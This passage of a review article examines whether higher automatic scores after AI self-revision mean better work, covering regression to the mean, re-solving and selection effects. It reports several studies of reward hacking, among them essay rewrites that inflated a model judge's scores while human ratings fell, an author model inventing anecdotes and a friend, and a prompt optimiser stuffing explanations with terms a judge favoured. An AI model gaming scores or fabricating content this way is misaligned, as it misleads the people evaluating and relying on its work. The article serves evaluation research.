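# Do Higher Scores After Revision Mean Better Work? Checking Automatic Metrics Against Human Inspection

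## What a higher second score can and cannot show

Self-revision means giving an AI model its own output and asking for a better version. The output can be an essay, a translation, a web page or an exam answer, and the request can be as short as "improve this". The method requires little more than a second call to the model, and many larger systems build on it by having one model write a draft and another review it. To check whether revision helped, researchers usually score both versions automatically, and the second score is often higher. A higher score doesn't establish that a person comparing the two versions would prefer the second, or that revising caused the increase.

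### The basic experiment

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) contains a minimal version of the experiment. A model answers a question, then responds again after receiving the same question, its previous answer, and an instruction to refine that answer. It gets no new information between the two responses, such as search results, tool output, or a hint from someone who knows the solution. A program extracts the final answer from each response and checks it against the answer key.

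The *first attempt* is the model's initial output, and the *second attempt* is the output it gives when asked to revise or try again. A *metric* is any automatic procedure that scores an output. The *score gain* is the second attempt's score minus the first's.

For exam questions, the metric can be a simple match with the answer key, but essays and translations need a more flexible metric. A *reference-based* metric compares the output with an answer written by a human. BLEU, long the default in machine translation, counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one. A *reference-free* metric scores the output without a human answer. COMET, a family of neural metrics trained to predict human ratings of translations, includes both kinds. An *LLM judge* is a large language model prompted to score an output or choose between two.

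In *human inspection*, people read or view the outputs and decide whether the second attempt is better. In a *blind comparison*, they see both versions in random order without being told which is the revision. Du, Raheja and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Iterative Revision from Human-Written Text*, ran such a comparison on documents that human writers had revised. Three linguists judged each pair and could choose either text or neither. A revision scored 1 if they judged it better, −1 if they judged it worse, and 0 if they saw no improvement or could not agree.

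Inspection of this kind can settle whether the second output is better, but not whether revising the first output caused the improvement, because that depends on what the model would have produced without seeing the first output. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (Ning, Li and Yu, 2026) illustrates the difference with 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. A weaker model, GPT-4o-mini, answered 33.3% of them correctly. When a stronger model, Gemini Flash, reviewed and improved those answers, accuracy rose to 87.4%. But Gemini Flash scored 89.9% when it received the questions alone, with no draft. It had been *re-solving*, meaning that it produced new answers from the questions and did not need the first attempts.

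Ning and colleagues added one more condition, in which the stronger model got the review prompt with an empty placeholder where the draft should have been. It scored 90.4%. The whole gain of 54.1 points then splits exactly:

- re-solving, 89.9 − 33.3 = +56.6 points
- the review prompt and its format, 90.4 − 89.9 = +0.5
- the content of the draft, 87.4 − 90.4 = −3.0

The last two figures are too small to distinguish from zero. Re-solving plays an unusually large role here because one model is revising another's work. When a model revises its own work, a fresh attempt should on average score the same as the first, unless someone chooses which attempts to repeat.

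### Ranking systems and tracking changes

Researchers usually validate a metric by using it to rank systems. They average the metric over hundreds of outputs from each system and check whether the resulting order agrees with that of human raters. A metric can do well on this test and still be a poor guide to small changes in one text, mostly because averaging cancels out much of the error in individual scores.

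Suppose the true quality of outputs from many different models has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the metric's error on any one output has a standard deviation of 5. The correlation between score and quality is then 10/√(10² + 5²), or about 0.89, and most people would call the metric good. Now suppose a model revises those outputs, and the true changes in quality have a standard deviation of only 2. The score gain includes the errors from both attempts, which have a combined standard deviation of √(5² + 5²), or about 7.1. The correlation between score gain and true change is 2/√(2² + 7.1²), or about 0.27. This correlation is lower, even though the metric is the same, because the true differences are smaller and the error is larger.

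That calculation treats the two errors as independent, which is too pessimistic for many revisions. Two versions of one text share a topic, a length and most of their sentences, so the metric's scores may be wrong in the same way for both, and the shared error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the figure of 0.27 rises to 0.67. How strongly they correlate depends on what the revision changes. Correcting one wrong date barely affects the metric's error, but making the whole text longer, smoother and more confident may change it a lot.

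Evidence from machine translation suggests that related versions are easier to compare. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) measured how often metrics and human raters agree on which of two translation systems is better. A lead of 2 BLEU points matched the human verdict about 90% of the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time, close to chance, when the systems were unrelated. This supports using metrics on revisions. However, the comparisons used averages over whole test sets, and the successors were systems that engineers had set out to improve. Both conditions differ from those of a single paragraph that a model has rewritten on request.

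Health researchers ran into the same problem with questionnaires about pain, fatigue or quality of life. In *How discriminating are discriminative instruments?*, Hankins (2008) describes the standard framework, which separates instruments that tell people apart at one moment from those that measure change over time, typically the effect of a treatment. Instruments that measure change need *responsiveness*, which Revicki, Cella and colleagues (2006) define in *Responsiveness and minimal important differences for patient reported outcomes* as the ability to detect changes in health status. They insist that establishing responsiveness takes outside evidence. Researchers need an "anchor", such as a laboratory value, a clinician's rating or the patient's own overall verdict, to sort patients into those who improved, worsened or stayed the same before they can check whether the questionnaire scores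 match. According to a 2006 draft of the US Food and Drug Administration's *Guidance for industry*, an instrument is in doubt if patients have clearly changed but their scores have not, or if the scores respond to changes in something else. A metric for revised text can fail in either way, and the natural anchor for testing it is a blind comparison.

A responsive instrument may still register changes too small to matter. Researchers therefore use a second quantity, the *minimal important difference*, which is the smallest change in score that patients perceive as beneficial or that would lead to a change in treatment. One way to estimate it is to ask patients how much better they feel and take the average score change among those who report a small improvement. If patients who report no change also gained points, researchers subtract their average gain. For example, if the slightly improved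 patients gained 8 points and the stable ones 3, the minimal important difference is 5. Revicki and colleagues put typical values at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations and warn that no single value holds for every group of patients. Kocmi and colleagues worked out comparable cutoffs for translation metrics.

Fewer studies have directly tested the responsiveness of text metrics, and the results are not encouraging. Du and colleagues took seven documents through three rounds of human revision. In the first round, the linguists' verdicts averaged +0.43, meaning that three more documents improved than worsened, yet automatic measures of fluency and coherence both fell. Seven documents is a very small sample, but the linguists also approved, on balance, of single-sentence edits that writers had made to improve fluency or coherence, so it is hard to attribute the falling scores to harmful revisions.

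In a larger test of LLM judges, *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), two models rewrote the presentation of 120 conference papers under instructions to leave the scientific content alone. Five AI reviewers then scored the results under an ordinary and a strict review prompt. The paper rankings were similar under both prompts (rank correlation 0.862), but the gains from rewriting were barely correlated (0.081). This may be partly because rewrites that preserve content give a reviewer little real change to find. Even so, the result shows that an AI reviewer can rank papers consistently while its score gains depend on the prompt.

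### One score gain, several outcomes

Suppose a model is asked to revise 100 outputs, and it changes 60 and returns 40 unchanged. In a blind comparison of the two versions of each changed output, readers prefer the revision in 27 cases and the original in 15, and they cannot tell which is better in 18.

The *discernible share* is the fraction of changed outputs for which people can say that one version is better, here 42 of 60, or 70%. *Net improvement* is the share of all outputs, including unchanged ones, judged better after revision minus the share judged worse, here 27 − 15 = 12 of 100. Among changed outputs alone it would be 12 of 60, or 20%, so readers need to check which denominator is used. If each of the 42 judgments were a fair coin flip, a split at least as uneven as 27 to 15, in either direction, would occur about nine times in a hundred, so even this result would benefit from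 a larger sample of outputs.

The average score gain doesn't show either number. In the first three rows below, the metric matches readers' judgments, adding 10 points wherever they see an improvement, subtracting 10 wherever they see damage, and leaving all other scores unchanged. In the last row, it adds 2 points to every changed output, perhaps because each now has a closing sentence, but readers have no preference between the versions.

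| Outcome among 60 changed outputs | Better | Worse | Cannot tell | Discernible share | Net improvement | Mean score gain over 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 27 | 15 | 18 | 70% | 12 of 100 | 1.2 |
| Few visible changes, all for the better | 12 | 0 | 48 | 20% | 12 of 100 | 1.2 |
| Every change visible, many for the worse | 36 | 24 | 0 | 100% | 12 of 100 | 1.2 |
| No visible improvement or damage | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% | 0 of 100 | 1.2 |

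Someone deciding whether to turn revision on would treat these four cases very differently. In the second, revision is safe but mostly has little effect. In the third, one output in four gets worse, which could be unacceptable for medical advice but tolerable for advertising copy. The first case would also produce the third row's numbers if the experimenters dropped the "cannot tell" option and readers split the 18 doubtful pairs evenly by guessing. A high discernible share therefore means little unless readers were free to say they saw no difference. Revision can also do worse than in any of these rows. When essays were rewritten for a model judge, their scores rose while readers' ratings fell.

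The same calculation applies when answers are either right or wrong. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) defines the change in accuracy as recoveries (wrong answers that become right) minus regressions (right answers that become wrong). A net gain of two correct answers may come from two recoveries and no regressions, or from twenty recoveries and eighteen regressions.

### Retrying only the failures

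A model that answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, independently on every try, gets about 50 right on the first pass. If someone with the answer key then has it retry only the questions it got wrong, it gets about 25 of those right, raising the total to about 75. A third round would bring the total to about 87, and after *k* rounds the expected share of correct answers is 1 − (1/2)^*k*. The model has revised nothing and is no better than it was at the start. If it had retried all 100 questions, about 25 wrong answers would have become right and about 25 right answers would have become wrong, leaving the total at about 50.

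The failures alone went from 0% correct to 50%, the model's ordinary rate. This is *regression to the mean*: results picked out for being extreme are extreme partly by luck, and on a second measurement the luck averages out. The same happens with graded scores. If the scores on two tries have the same mean *m*, the same spread and a correlation of *r*, outputs that scored *s* the first time will average about *m* + *r*(*s* − *m*) the second time. With a mean of 60 and a correlation of 0.7, a batch selected for its poor average of 40 will average about 46 on the second try without any edits. The effect disappears only when luck plays no part, as with a model that always gets the same 50 questions right and the same 50 wrong and so gains nothing from retries.

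Stechly, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong*, found this pattern in a real system. They gave GPT-4 100 puzzles that involve colouring a network so that no two linked points share a colour. It solved 16 on the first try. When an outside program checked each answer and sent the failures back, up to fifteen times, the number solved rose to about 40. The model did not seem to be learning from the feedback, since a bare "this is not correct" worked about as well as a full list of the errors. When they instead asked for fifteen separate answers to each puzzle, with no feedback, and had the checker pick out any correct one, the result was again 40. Some puzzles were evidently out of the model's reach, because a 16% chance on each of fifteen tries at every puzzle would have solved about 93. When GPT-4 had to do the checking itself, only one puzzle ended with a correct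 answer, because the model failed to recognise correct colourings it had produced along the way.

Some of the early enthusiasm for self-correction rested on flawed experiments that used the correct label to decide when to stop revising, so right answers were never changed to wrong ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) reproduced the large gains reported in earlier work with this setup, but found that accuracy fell without the label.

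Telling a model that its answer was wrong gives it information. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* that on a four-choice question, a model that drops its wrong first answer and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. Guessing this way on fifty failed questions would yield about 17 correct answers without any reasoning.

The way a researcher groups results can also introduce selection unintentionally. Li and colleagues grouped their papers by the AI reviewer's original score. After a rewrite that adjusted every aspect of the presentation at once, papers that had started between 1 and 3 on a ten-point scale rose by 1.42 points on average, and those that had started between 8 and 10 fell by 0.88. But when the researchers grouped the same papers by human reviewers' ratings, the average change was between +0.10 and +0.28 in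 every group, so the first pattern alone does not show that rewriting helps weak papers and harms strong ones. Li and colleagues suggest that regression to the mean and the limits of the scale explain part of that pattern. The second grouping fits this explanation, since chance errors in the AI reviewer's first score would not have affected the human ratings.

Separating the effect of revision from luck requires a control group that goes through everything except the revision. Scoring the unchanged first attempts again measures the luck in the scoring, which matters when an LLM judge gives the same text different marks on different runs. Making a fresh attempt from the question alone also measures the luck in the writing. Either control has to start from the same selected outputs and allow the same number of tries. In the example of the 50 failures, 25 succeed on a plain retry, so a revision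 method that also gets 25 to succeed has added nothing, and one that gets 35 to succeed has added 10.

### Where a score gain can come from

A score gain may have any of the following sources, and often has several at once.

- Real improvement, which people can confirm by inspection.
- Chance, in the writing or in the scoring.
- Selection, as when only failures get a second try or when the experimenter keeps the better of two attempts.
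- Style. *Pride and Prejudice* (2024) reports that self-refinement made text more fluent and easier to understand without raising its quality on the task. Readers may well value the fluency, but it is a different achievement from a more accurate translation.
- An exploited metric. *Reward hacking* is raising a score by exploiting its flaws instead of doing better what it is meant to measure. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, putting more emphasis on results already in the paper raised some AI reviewers' overall scores by up to 0.93 points on average.
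- Re-solving, where the second attempt is better but owes nothing to the first.
- Format repair. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, tested two very large models on five combinations of model and task and found gains of up to 27.5 percentage points. Wherever the scoring program could read both answers, fixes and new mistakes cancelled out exactly. The gains came from first attempts that the program had been unable to read and had therefore marked wrong.

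## Essays rewritten for a model judge

Reward hacking is usually discussed as a problem in training, where a model's parameters shift towards whatever earns a high score. It can also happen within a single conversation, with the parameters fixed, because each rewrite responds to the scores and comments on the previous one. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with college application essays. It is still one of the few studies to track both a model's scores and human ratings through several rounds of revision.

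### The essay experiment

The experiment started with 23 personal essays written by people. One model acted as both *judge*, scoring each essay against a rubric and suggesting improvements, and *author*, rewriting the essay in response. The rubric covered conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, each on a scale from 1 to 10, and the judge also gave an overall score. Both roles received the rubric and sample essays with their scores, and neither was told that the other was a model. Each essay went through five rounds of rewriting, and each rewrite replaced the previous version whether or not the score had gone up.

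Pan and colleagues also varied the number of previous rounds included in each role's prompt. The author's prompt had either one or three, and so did the judge's, which made four combinations. They ran all 23 essays through each combination, producing 92 sequences of rewrites, or *trajectories*, with GPT-3.5 and another 92 with GPT-4.

For the human ratings, they hired 23 native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and first tested them on essays of known quality. Three of these readers rated each essay on the same rubric, and none of them read two essays from the same trajectory. A third set of scores came from an *offline judge*, which was the same model with the same rubric. It scored each essay without the dialogue history, and its scores did not influence later rewrites.

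With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then rose far above the readers' and levelled off, while the readers' ratings fell at the last rewrite. The offline judge stayed close to the readers, so GPT-3.5 could match human ratings on average when it scored each essay in isolation. Grammar was the only item on which the judge inside the loop and the readers both reported continued improvement. On the other items, the readers' ratings either stopped improving after the first rewrite or fell towards the end.

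The effect was milder with GPT-4. Its judge also scored the rewrites higher than the readers did, but the readers' ratings rose in the later rounds, so the scores exaggerated an improvement that was at least partly real.

### Two trajectories up close

The paper prints one GPT-3.5 trajectory in full, for an essay about a student whose choral speaking team doesn't turn up for practice. The table gives the average of the judge's five item scores (originality has a separate score in the printed output).

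| Version | Main change from the previous version | Average item score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | | 5.8 |
| Rewrite 1 | New wording throughout | 7.6 |
| Rewrite 2 | More ornate opening, two closing sentences about leadership | 8.6 |
| Rewrite 3 | None | 8.0 |
| Rewrite 4 | Final joke removed, two more sentences about leadership | 8.6 |
| Rewrite 5 | One more sentence about leadership | 8.0 |

After the first rewrite, the author mostly added general statements about leadership to the end. The joke it deleted was also the only mention of the team reaching the top three, as the student had promised. The third rewrite was identical to the second, yet its score for details dropped from 9 to 7. Chance or the longer history could explain the drop, but either way it is a reason not to read much into a half-point change in one essay.

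The printed GPT-4 trajectory has a different problem: the author model added personal details that are not in the original essay. The original gives general advice about happiness, and the judge asked for personal anecdotes. The author model added one in which the writer comes across a quotation from Seneca during "my college years", although the essay is for a college application. In the next round it added a lawyer friend called Lisa. The judge praised the first anecdote for its personal touch and raised the score for depth from 7 to 9.

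### What readers could judge from one essay at a time

A reader who had only the finished essay could not have known that the model had made up these anecdotes, which is one drawback of rating each essay on its own. Another is that different people rated each version, so the difference in ratings between two versions partly reflects how strict the raters were.

Suppose individual ratings of the same essay have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The difference between two versions, each rated by three people, then has a standard error of 1.5 × √(2/3), or about 1.2 points, so a real improvement of one point in a single essay would be hard to distinguish from noise. Averaging over 23 essays reduces the standard error to about 0.26, which would make the same improvement easy to detect.

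The design therefore measures the average change well but does not reliably show what happened to any particular essay. Measuring the discernible share or the net improvement would require a blind comparison of the original with the last rewrite.

Single ratings do have advantages. Readers who don't know that an essay has been rewritten five times can't score it higher for that reason. An admissions officer also reads only the version the applicant sends, so for this kind of text a single rating is close to the judgment that matters.

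### Why the history matters

With GPT-3.5, the gap between judge and readers was obvious when both roles could see the same number of previous rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. Unexpectedly, the gap was no longer statistically significant when one role could see three rounds and the other only one. The total amount of context can't explain this, because the mismatched settings provide more context than the setting where both roles see one round.

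Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history makes the roles of judge and author less distinct. As the dialogue grows, the instructions that separate the roles make up a smaller part of the prompt, and the model may misread the rubric in the same way in both. The printed GPT-3.5 trajectory is at least compatible with this idea, since the judge's comments on the first three rewrites open with nearly the same four sentences. But each setting had only 23 essays, so a gap may still exist even if it wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that shared history inflated the scores is stronger than the evidence for this explanation of it.

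More recent work confirms that a judge's scores depend on what else is in its prompt. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models score 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and included an earlier score, drawn at random from below the acceptance threshold of 4. Seven of the eight models then gave the same texts lower scores, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Where the researchers added a warning to disregard the added information, scores dropped just as much.

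In that experiment, low earlier scores pulled the new scores down. The earlier scores in the essay loop were also lower than the later ones, so the same kind of anchoring should have slowed the rise. Anchoring therefore doesn't explain the inflation, but the experiment shows that a score given inside a revision loop can change when the text has not.

Researchers can therefore check any reported score gain with little effort by having the same judge rescore the first and last versions. Each version goes into a new conversation with the same rubric, but without the earlier comments, the earlier scores or any mention of revision. Averaging the results of a few repeats reduces the effect of chance. If the score rose by 3 points during the revision loop but rises by only 1 point on rescoring, the other 2 points came from the conversation.

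The remaining point may still not be an improvement that people would recognise, because a fresh judge can have the same blind spots as the old one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on its own verdicts about its answers to school mathematics problems. The share of answers it accepted as correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Judges from two other model families, which had played no part in the training, also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before grading, its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 72% to 1%. That remedy needs a question with a definite answer, which an essay prompt doesn't have. Training also pushes towards higher scores much harder than five rewrites do, so these results show that rescoring can't guarantee a real improvement,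 but they don't estimate how often it fails.

A fresh conversation may help a model find errors as well as score work. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 documents, programs and presentation scripts. Song scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were genuine. A review in a new conversation scored 28.6%, and a second review in the conversation that had produced the work scored 21.7%. But a single review in the original conversation scored 27.1%, too close to 28.6% to call a difference. The study therefore supports only the fairly narrow conclusion that asking for another review in the same conversation does little good.

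### Inflated scores in translation

*Pride and Prejudice* measures *self-bias*, the average amount by which a model's score for its own output exceeds the output's true quality. A perfect translation scores 0, and each minor error subtracts 1 point and each major error 5, down to a minimum of −25. A graduate student marked errors in 50 Yoruba-to-English translations from each of three models, before and after ten rounds of refinement. The translations had not measurably improved for any of the models, but self-bias had grown from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5.

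In one case, the source sentence was about four-month-old mice that used to be diabetic, but GPT-4's version described four rats that had developed diabetes. Two refinements changed the phrasing but kept the mistake. The human score was −11 both before and after the refinements, while GPT-4's own score rose from −11 to a perfect 0.

Part of this inflation probably comes from selection, because the loop, unlike the essay experiment, keeps a rewrite only if the model's own score goes up. If the rewrites never changed the quality and each score included independent random error, the score kept after ten rewrites would be the highest of eleven draws, on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean. Another experiment in the paper shows the effect of selection without any revision. When LLaMA2-7B produced 32 separate translations and picked the one it scored highest, its self-bias was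 20.9 points, compared with 8.8 for a single translation.

When the feedback was accurate, all three models produced translations that scored better on a reference-based metric, round after round. This feedback came from a second model that could see a human translation and pointed out the location, type and severity of each error without giving the correction. The models could use good criticism but didn't reliably produce it themselves. The human evidence is more limited than in the essay study because it comes from one annotator and one language pair.

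### Edits aimed at a metric

This kind of failure can also occur without a judge that writes comments. In *Investigating Content Planning for Navigating Trade-offs in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue*, Chawla, Rashkin and colleagues (2024) studied a system that answered a user from a given passage. The system drafted a short plan for the reply, such as a list of keywords, then wrote the reply from it. A separate editor, trained on plans behind high-scoring and low-scoring replies, revised the plan up to nine times. One automatic metric measured whether the passage supported the reply (*attribution*), and another whether the reply fitted the conversation (*specificity*). Three people rated each reply to 100 test examples on the same two qualities.

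The table reports the harmonic mean of the two qualities. The automatic and human figures use different scales, so only the changes are comparable.

| Type of plan | Automatic, before edits | Automatic, after nine | Human, before edits | Human, after nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.455 | 0.479 | 0.822 | 0.811 |
| Structural features | 0.466 | 0.490 | 0.787 | 0.787 |
| Both | 0.456 | 0.481 | 0.792 | 0.776 |

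The automatic figure rose for every type of plan, but the human figure did not rise for any of them. The declines in the human figure are too small to show that the replies got worse, because the underlying ratings have standard errors of about 0.02. Chawla and colleagues noticed that edited replies tended to be shorter and blander, which happened to earn them higher scores on the specificity metric. In one reply about iguanas, a plain "yes" replaced the opening admission of uncertainty, and the fact that followed stayed the same. The system edits plans rather than finished text, so it is related to self-revision but not strictly an example of it.

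*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that rewrote the prompt for a system that finds software defects. The LLM judge favoured certain technical terms, so the optimiser made the system open every explanation with a standard paragraph full of them. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, reports that the share of explanations that passed the judge rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the precision of the defect reports stayed the same. A shortcut like this does more damage in a shared prompt than in one essay because it affects every later output, but it is also easier to spot because anyone can read the prompt.

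In these cases the metric or judge was flawed by accident. *Specification Self-Correction* (2025) reports that models given deliberately flawed instructions in creative writing and coding tasks exploited the flaw 50% to 70% of the time. When the models then critiqued their own work and revised the instructions, they usually removed over 90% of the flaws. That remedy suits a rubric that rewards the wrong thing, but it is less clear that it would have helped with the essays, where human readers used the same rubric without trouble.

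### Do models resist corrections to their own drafts?

If models favour their own writing, they might also turn down good corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026) looked for this in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, using tasks that a program can check, such as writing in capital letters or including a given word. They collected 85 drafts that broke an instruction and, for each, found an edit that fixed the problem without breaking anything else. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation. A model from another family made the same decision in a new conversation.

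Models rejected 15.3% of the good edits to their own drafts, while other models rejected 20.4%. The difference of −5.1 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval from −12.9 to +2.7, so there is no sign that models reject good edits more often when the draft is their own. Guey and Bougault caution that their sample could not exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison also does not separate the effect of authorship from the strictness of the other model. In all four families, models rejected between 14% and 18% of the good edits to their own drafts, whereas the rate for outside models ranged from 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they were judging.

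This result doesn't contradict the essay study. The essay author readily took up suggestions, even inventing a friend, and the problem was the scores that followed. The tasks also differ. Whether a text is in capitals is a matter of fact, and the essay judge likewise agreed best with readers on grammar, the most checkable item in its rubric. Guey and Bougault used mid-tier models and did not test revisions of style or argument, where self-preference would have more opportunity to influence judgments.

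### Does the gap persist in newer models?

Nobody appears to have repeated the essay experiment with human readers and models from 2025 or 2026. The smaller gap with GPT-4 is a reason to expect less inflation from stronger models, but it comes from comparing two models that are now old.

The closest recent test is in an appendix to *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026). A model revised 40 machine learning research proposals over six rounds, using feedback from a judge that came from a different model family and kept no history between rounds. When the same judge rescored the final versions with new random seeds, they still scored 0.30 standard deviations higher than the originals (95% interval 0.10 to 0.53). To check whether the revisions had only adapted to that judge's scoring, Zhang and Yang had a judge from another family score them against proposals revised without the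 feedback. Here the feedback improved scores by 0.06 standard deviations, and the data exclude an improvement of 0.26 or more.

Removing the history seems to remove the large inflation, which fits how the offline judge behaved in 2024. But this experiment had no shared-history version for comparison. No human read the proposals either, so a quality that all the judges overrate would have gone unnoticed.

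The best evidence that a score can guide revision towards better writing comes from a metric built for the purpose. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, trained a metric on paragraphs from before and after professional writers edited them. They then generated 20 edits of each of 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and discarded edits that scored below the draft. Nine professional writers ranked the draft, a random surviving edit and the highest-scoring edit, with 1 as the best rank. The drafts averaged 2.26, the random edits 2.09 and the highest-scoring edits 1.58. Choosing among edits with a good metric evidently improved the writing more than editing alone.

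The size of the score difference also mattered. Individual writers preferred the higher-scoring of two versions only 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point on the metric's ten-point scale, but 80% of the time when they were more than 3 points apart. General-purpose models were much worse judges of writing. On a benchmark of 4,729 human preferences between pairs of texts, the trained metric agreed with people 74% of the time, while GPT-4o, prompted without examples, agreed only 41% of the time. The later reasoning model o3 reached 64%, so newer judges may be catching up.

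## Research papers revised after machine review

A peer review lists separate criticisms of a paper, such as a missing comparison or an unclear method section. This makes a revised paper easier to check than a revised essay, because a reader can see whether the new version deals with each criticism. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025; not the team behind the rhetoric experiment) did this for papers that an AI reviewer had scored higher after revision. They concluded that the human check supported the higher scores. The check does show that revision fixed some problems, but luck and smoother wording could account for much of the gain.

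### A simulated conference

Li and colleagues collected 100 human-written papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and had a research agent write 100 more from the same keywords. For each paper, the agent chose an idea, planned experiments and wrote the text, but it presented predicted results as findings instead of running the experiments.

A review agent running on DeepSeek-R1 scored every paper from 1 to 10. It played three reviewers, who each gave a score, read a rebuttal from simulated authors and scored the paper again. It also played an area chair, who added a seventh score, and the paper's overall score was the average of all seven. Papers that averaged 6 or more were accepted. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, revised the rest in response to the reviews, and the review agent scored them again.

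Scores for the 22 machine-written papers in this group rose from 5.79 to 6.09. Scores for the 35 human-written papers, which were all those with available source files, rose from 5.66 to 6.02. Both increases were statistically significant.

Papers that still scored below 6 were revised and reviewed again. All the machine-written papers had passed after two revisions, while 5% of the human-written papers were still failing after five. These acceptance rates are weak evidence of quality, because a paper had several tries and had to score at least 6 only once.

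### Checking one criticism at a time

The human check covered the 22 machine-written papers and had four steps.

1. GPT-5 compared the reviews of the two versions and sorted the criticisms of the original by whether they came up again. It found 133 that did and 117 that did not.
2. The researchers set aside 56 of the repeated criticisms because no rewording could fix them. Some asked for extra baselines, for example, which would have required new experiments.
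3. For each of the 117 criticisms that had disappeared, GPT-5 extracted the relevant paragraphs from both versions.
4. Two of the paper's co-authors independently judged whether the revision had addressed the criticism. It counted as improved only if both said yes, which happened 81 times.

Li and colleagues report the result as 81 of 174 criticisms, or 46.55%, but the counts in their appendix don't add up to 174. Setting aside 56 of the 133 repeated criticisms leaves 77, and the other 117 bring the total to 194. With that total, the share would be 41.8%.

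| Criticisms of the original papers | Number | Did people check them? | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated, not fixable by rewording | 56 | No | Set aside |
| Repeated, fixable by rewording | 77 | No | Counted as none |
| Not repeated | 117 | Yes | 81 |

The 77 criticisms in the middle row counted as not improved because the AI reviewer had raised them again; nobody read the paragraphs concerned. The success rate is 69% among the criticisms that people checked, 42% among those that rewording could fix, and 32% among all 250.

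Some features of this design probably make the figure too low. A revision may have partly fixed a problem that the reviewer still mentioned, and a single dissenting annotator was enough to rule out an improvement. On the other hand, the annotators were co-authors of the study and knew which version was the revision. *AutoSupervision* (2026) sorts criticisms more finely, into resolved, partially resolved and unresolved, and links each verdict to specific passages in the revised paper.

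A count of fixed criticisms can't show whether the whole paper got better. A revision that clarifies three paragraphs may also add a false claim to a fourth, and the annotators had no way to record that. Some of the criticisms may also be mistaken, and addressing those may not improve the paper. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that expert scientists judged GPT-5.2's reviews to match or exceed those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers, but also found factual errors in reviews by every AI system tested.

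The papers averaged nearly four fixes each, which is consistent with a real gain of 0.3 points. A more direct test would check whether the papers with the most fixes also gained the most points.

### How much could be luck?

The model revised only papers that had scored below 6, so some of the gain is probably regression to the mean. Li and colleagues did not rescore unchanged papers to measure this effect, but the first-round averages limit its size, because regression would not be expected to raise scores past the group's average. The 100 human-written papers averaged 5.94, so on average regression could explain at most 0.27 of the 0.36 points that the revised ones gained. The machine-written papers averaged 6.21, above the 6.09 that the revised ones reached, so regression could in principle explain their whole gain. That would require a correlation of about 0.3 between two scorings of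 the same paper, and the review agent's actual correlation is unknown.

Three other AI reviewers also scored the machine-written papers before and after revision. They had played no part in selecting the papers, so the papers were not chosen for having low first scores from these reviewers.

| Reviewer | Original | Revised | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, which selected the papers | 5.79 | 6.09 | 0.30 |
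| GPT-4o | 6.07 | 6.17 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 | 6.01 | 6.20 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6.10 | 6.10 | 0.00 |

All three gave the originals an average above the acceptance threshold, and their gains average about 0.10, a third of DeepSeek's. The other two-thirds of DeepSeek's gain could be regression to the mean, or the revisions could have suited the reviewer whose comments guided them, and the table doesn't show which.

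*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested repeated machine review and revision on 984 papers submitted to a reviewing system for language technology conferences. One model, Qwen3.6-35B, reviewed each paper and edited it in response, for ten rounds. It could change only the presentation in one setting, and in another could do whatever might get the paper accepted, including fabricating evidence. As a control, the model also scored the unedited papers ten times. Scores ran from 1 to 5 in half-point steps.

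| Setting | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | 27% | 45% | 28% |
| Presentation only | 36% | 42% | 22% |
| Fabrication allowed | 36% | 36% | 28% |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after edits to their presentation, but they also rose for 27% of papers with no edits (first row), so the effect of editing is closer to 9 percentage points. The share of papers whose scores fell was also about 6 percentage points lower with editing. Permission to fabricate didn't help, perhaps because the model rarely used it and mostly added detail about methods.

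Scores for the unedited papers did not drift upward, because nobody had selected the papers by the AI reviewer's own scores. Even among papers that the human-run process had rejected, 26% scored higher and 29% scored lower without edits. After presentation-only edits, 42% of the rejected papers scored higher and 19% scored lower, so the edits did affect the scores. Hatzel and colleagues did not have human readers compare the versions, and they call for a study that does.

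### Better papers or smoother wording

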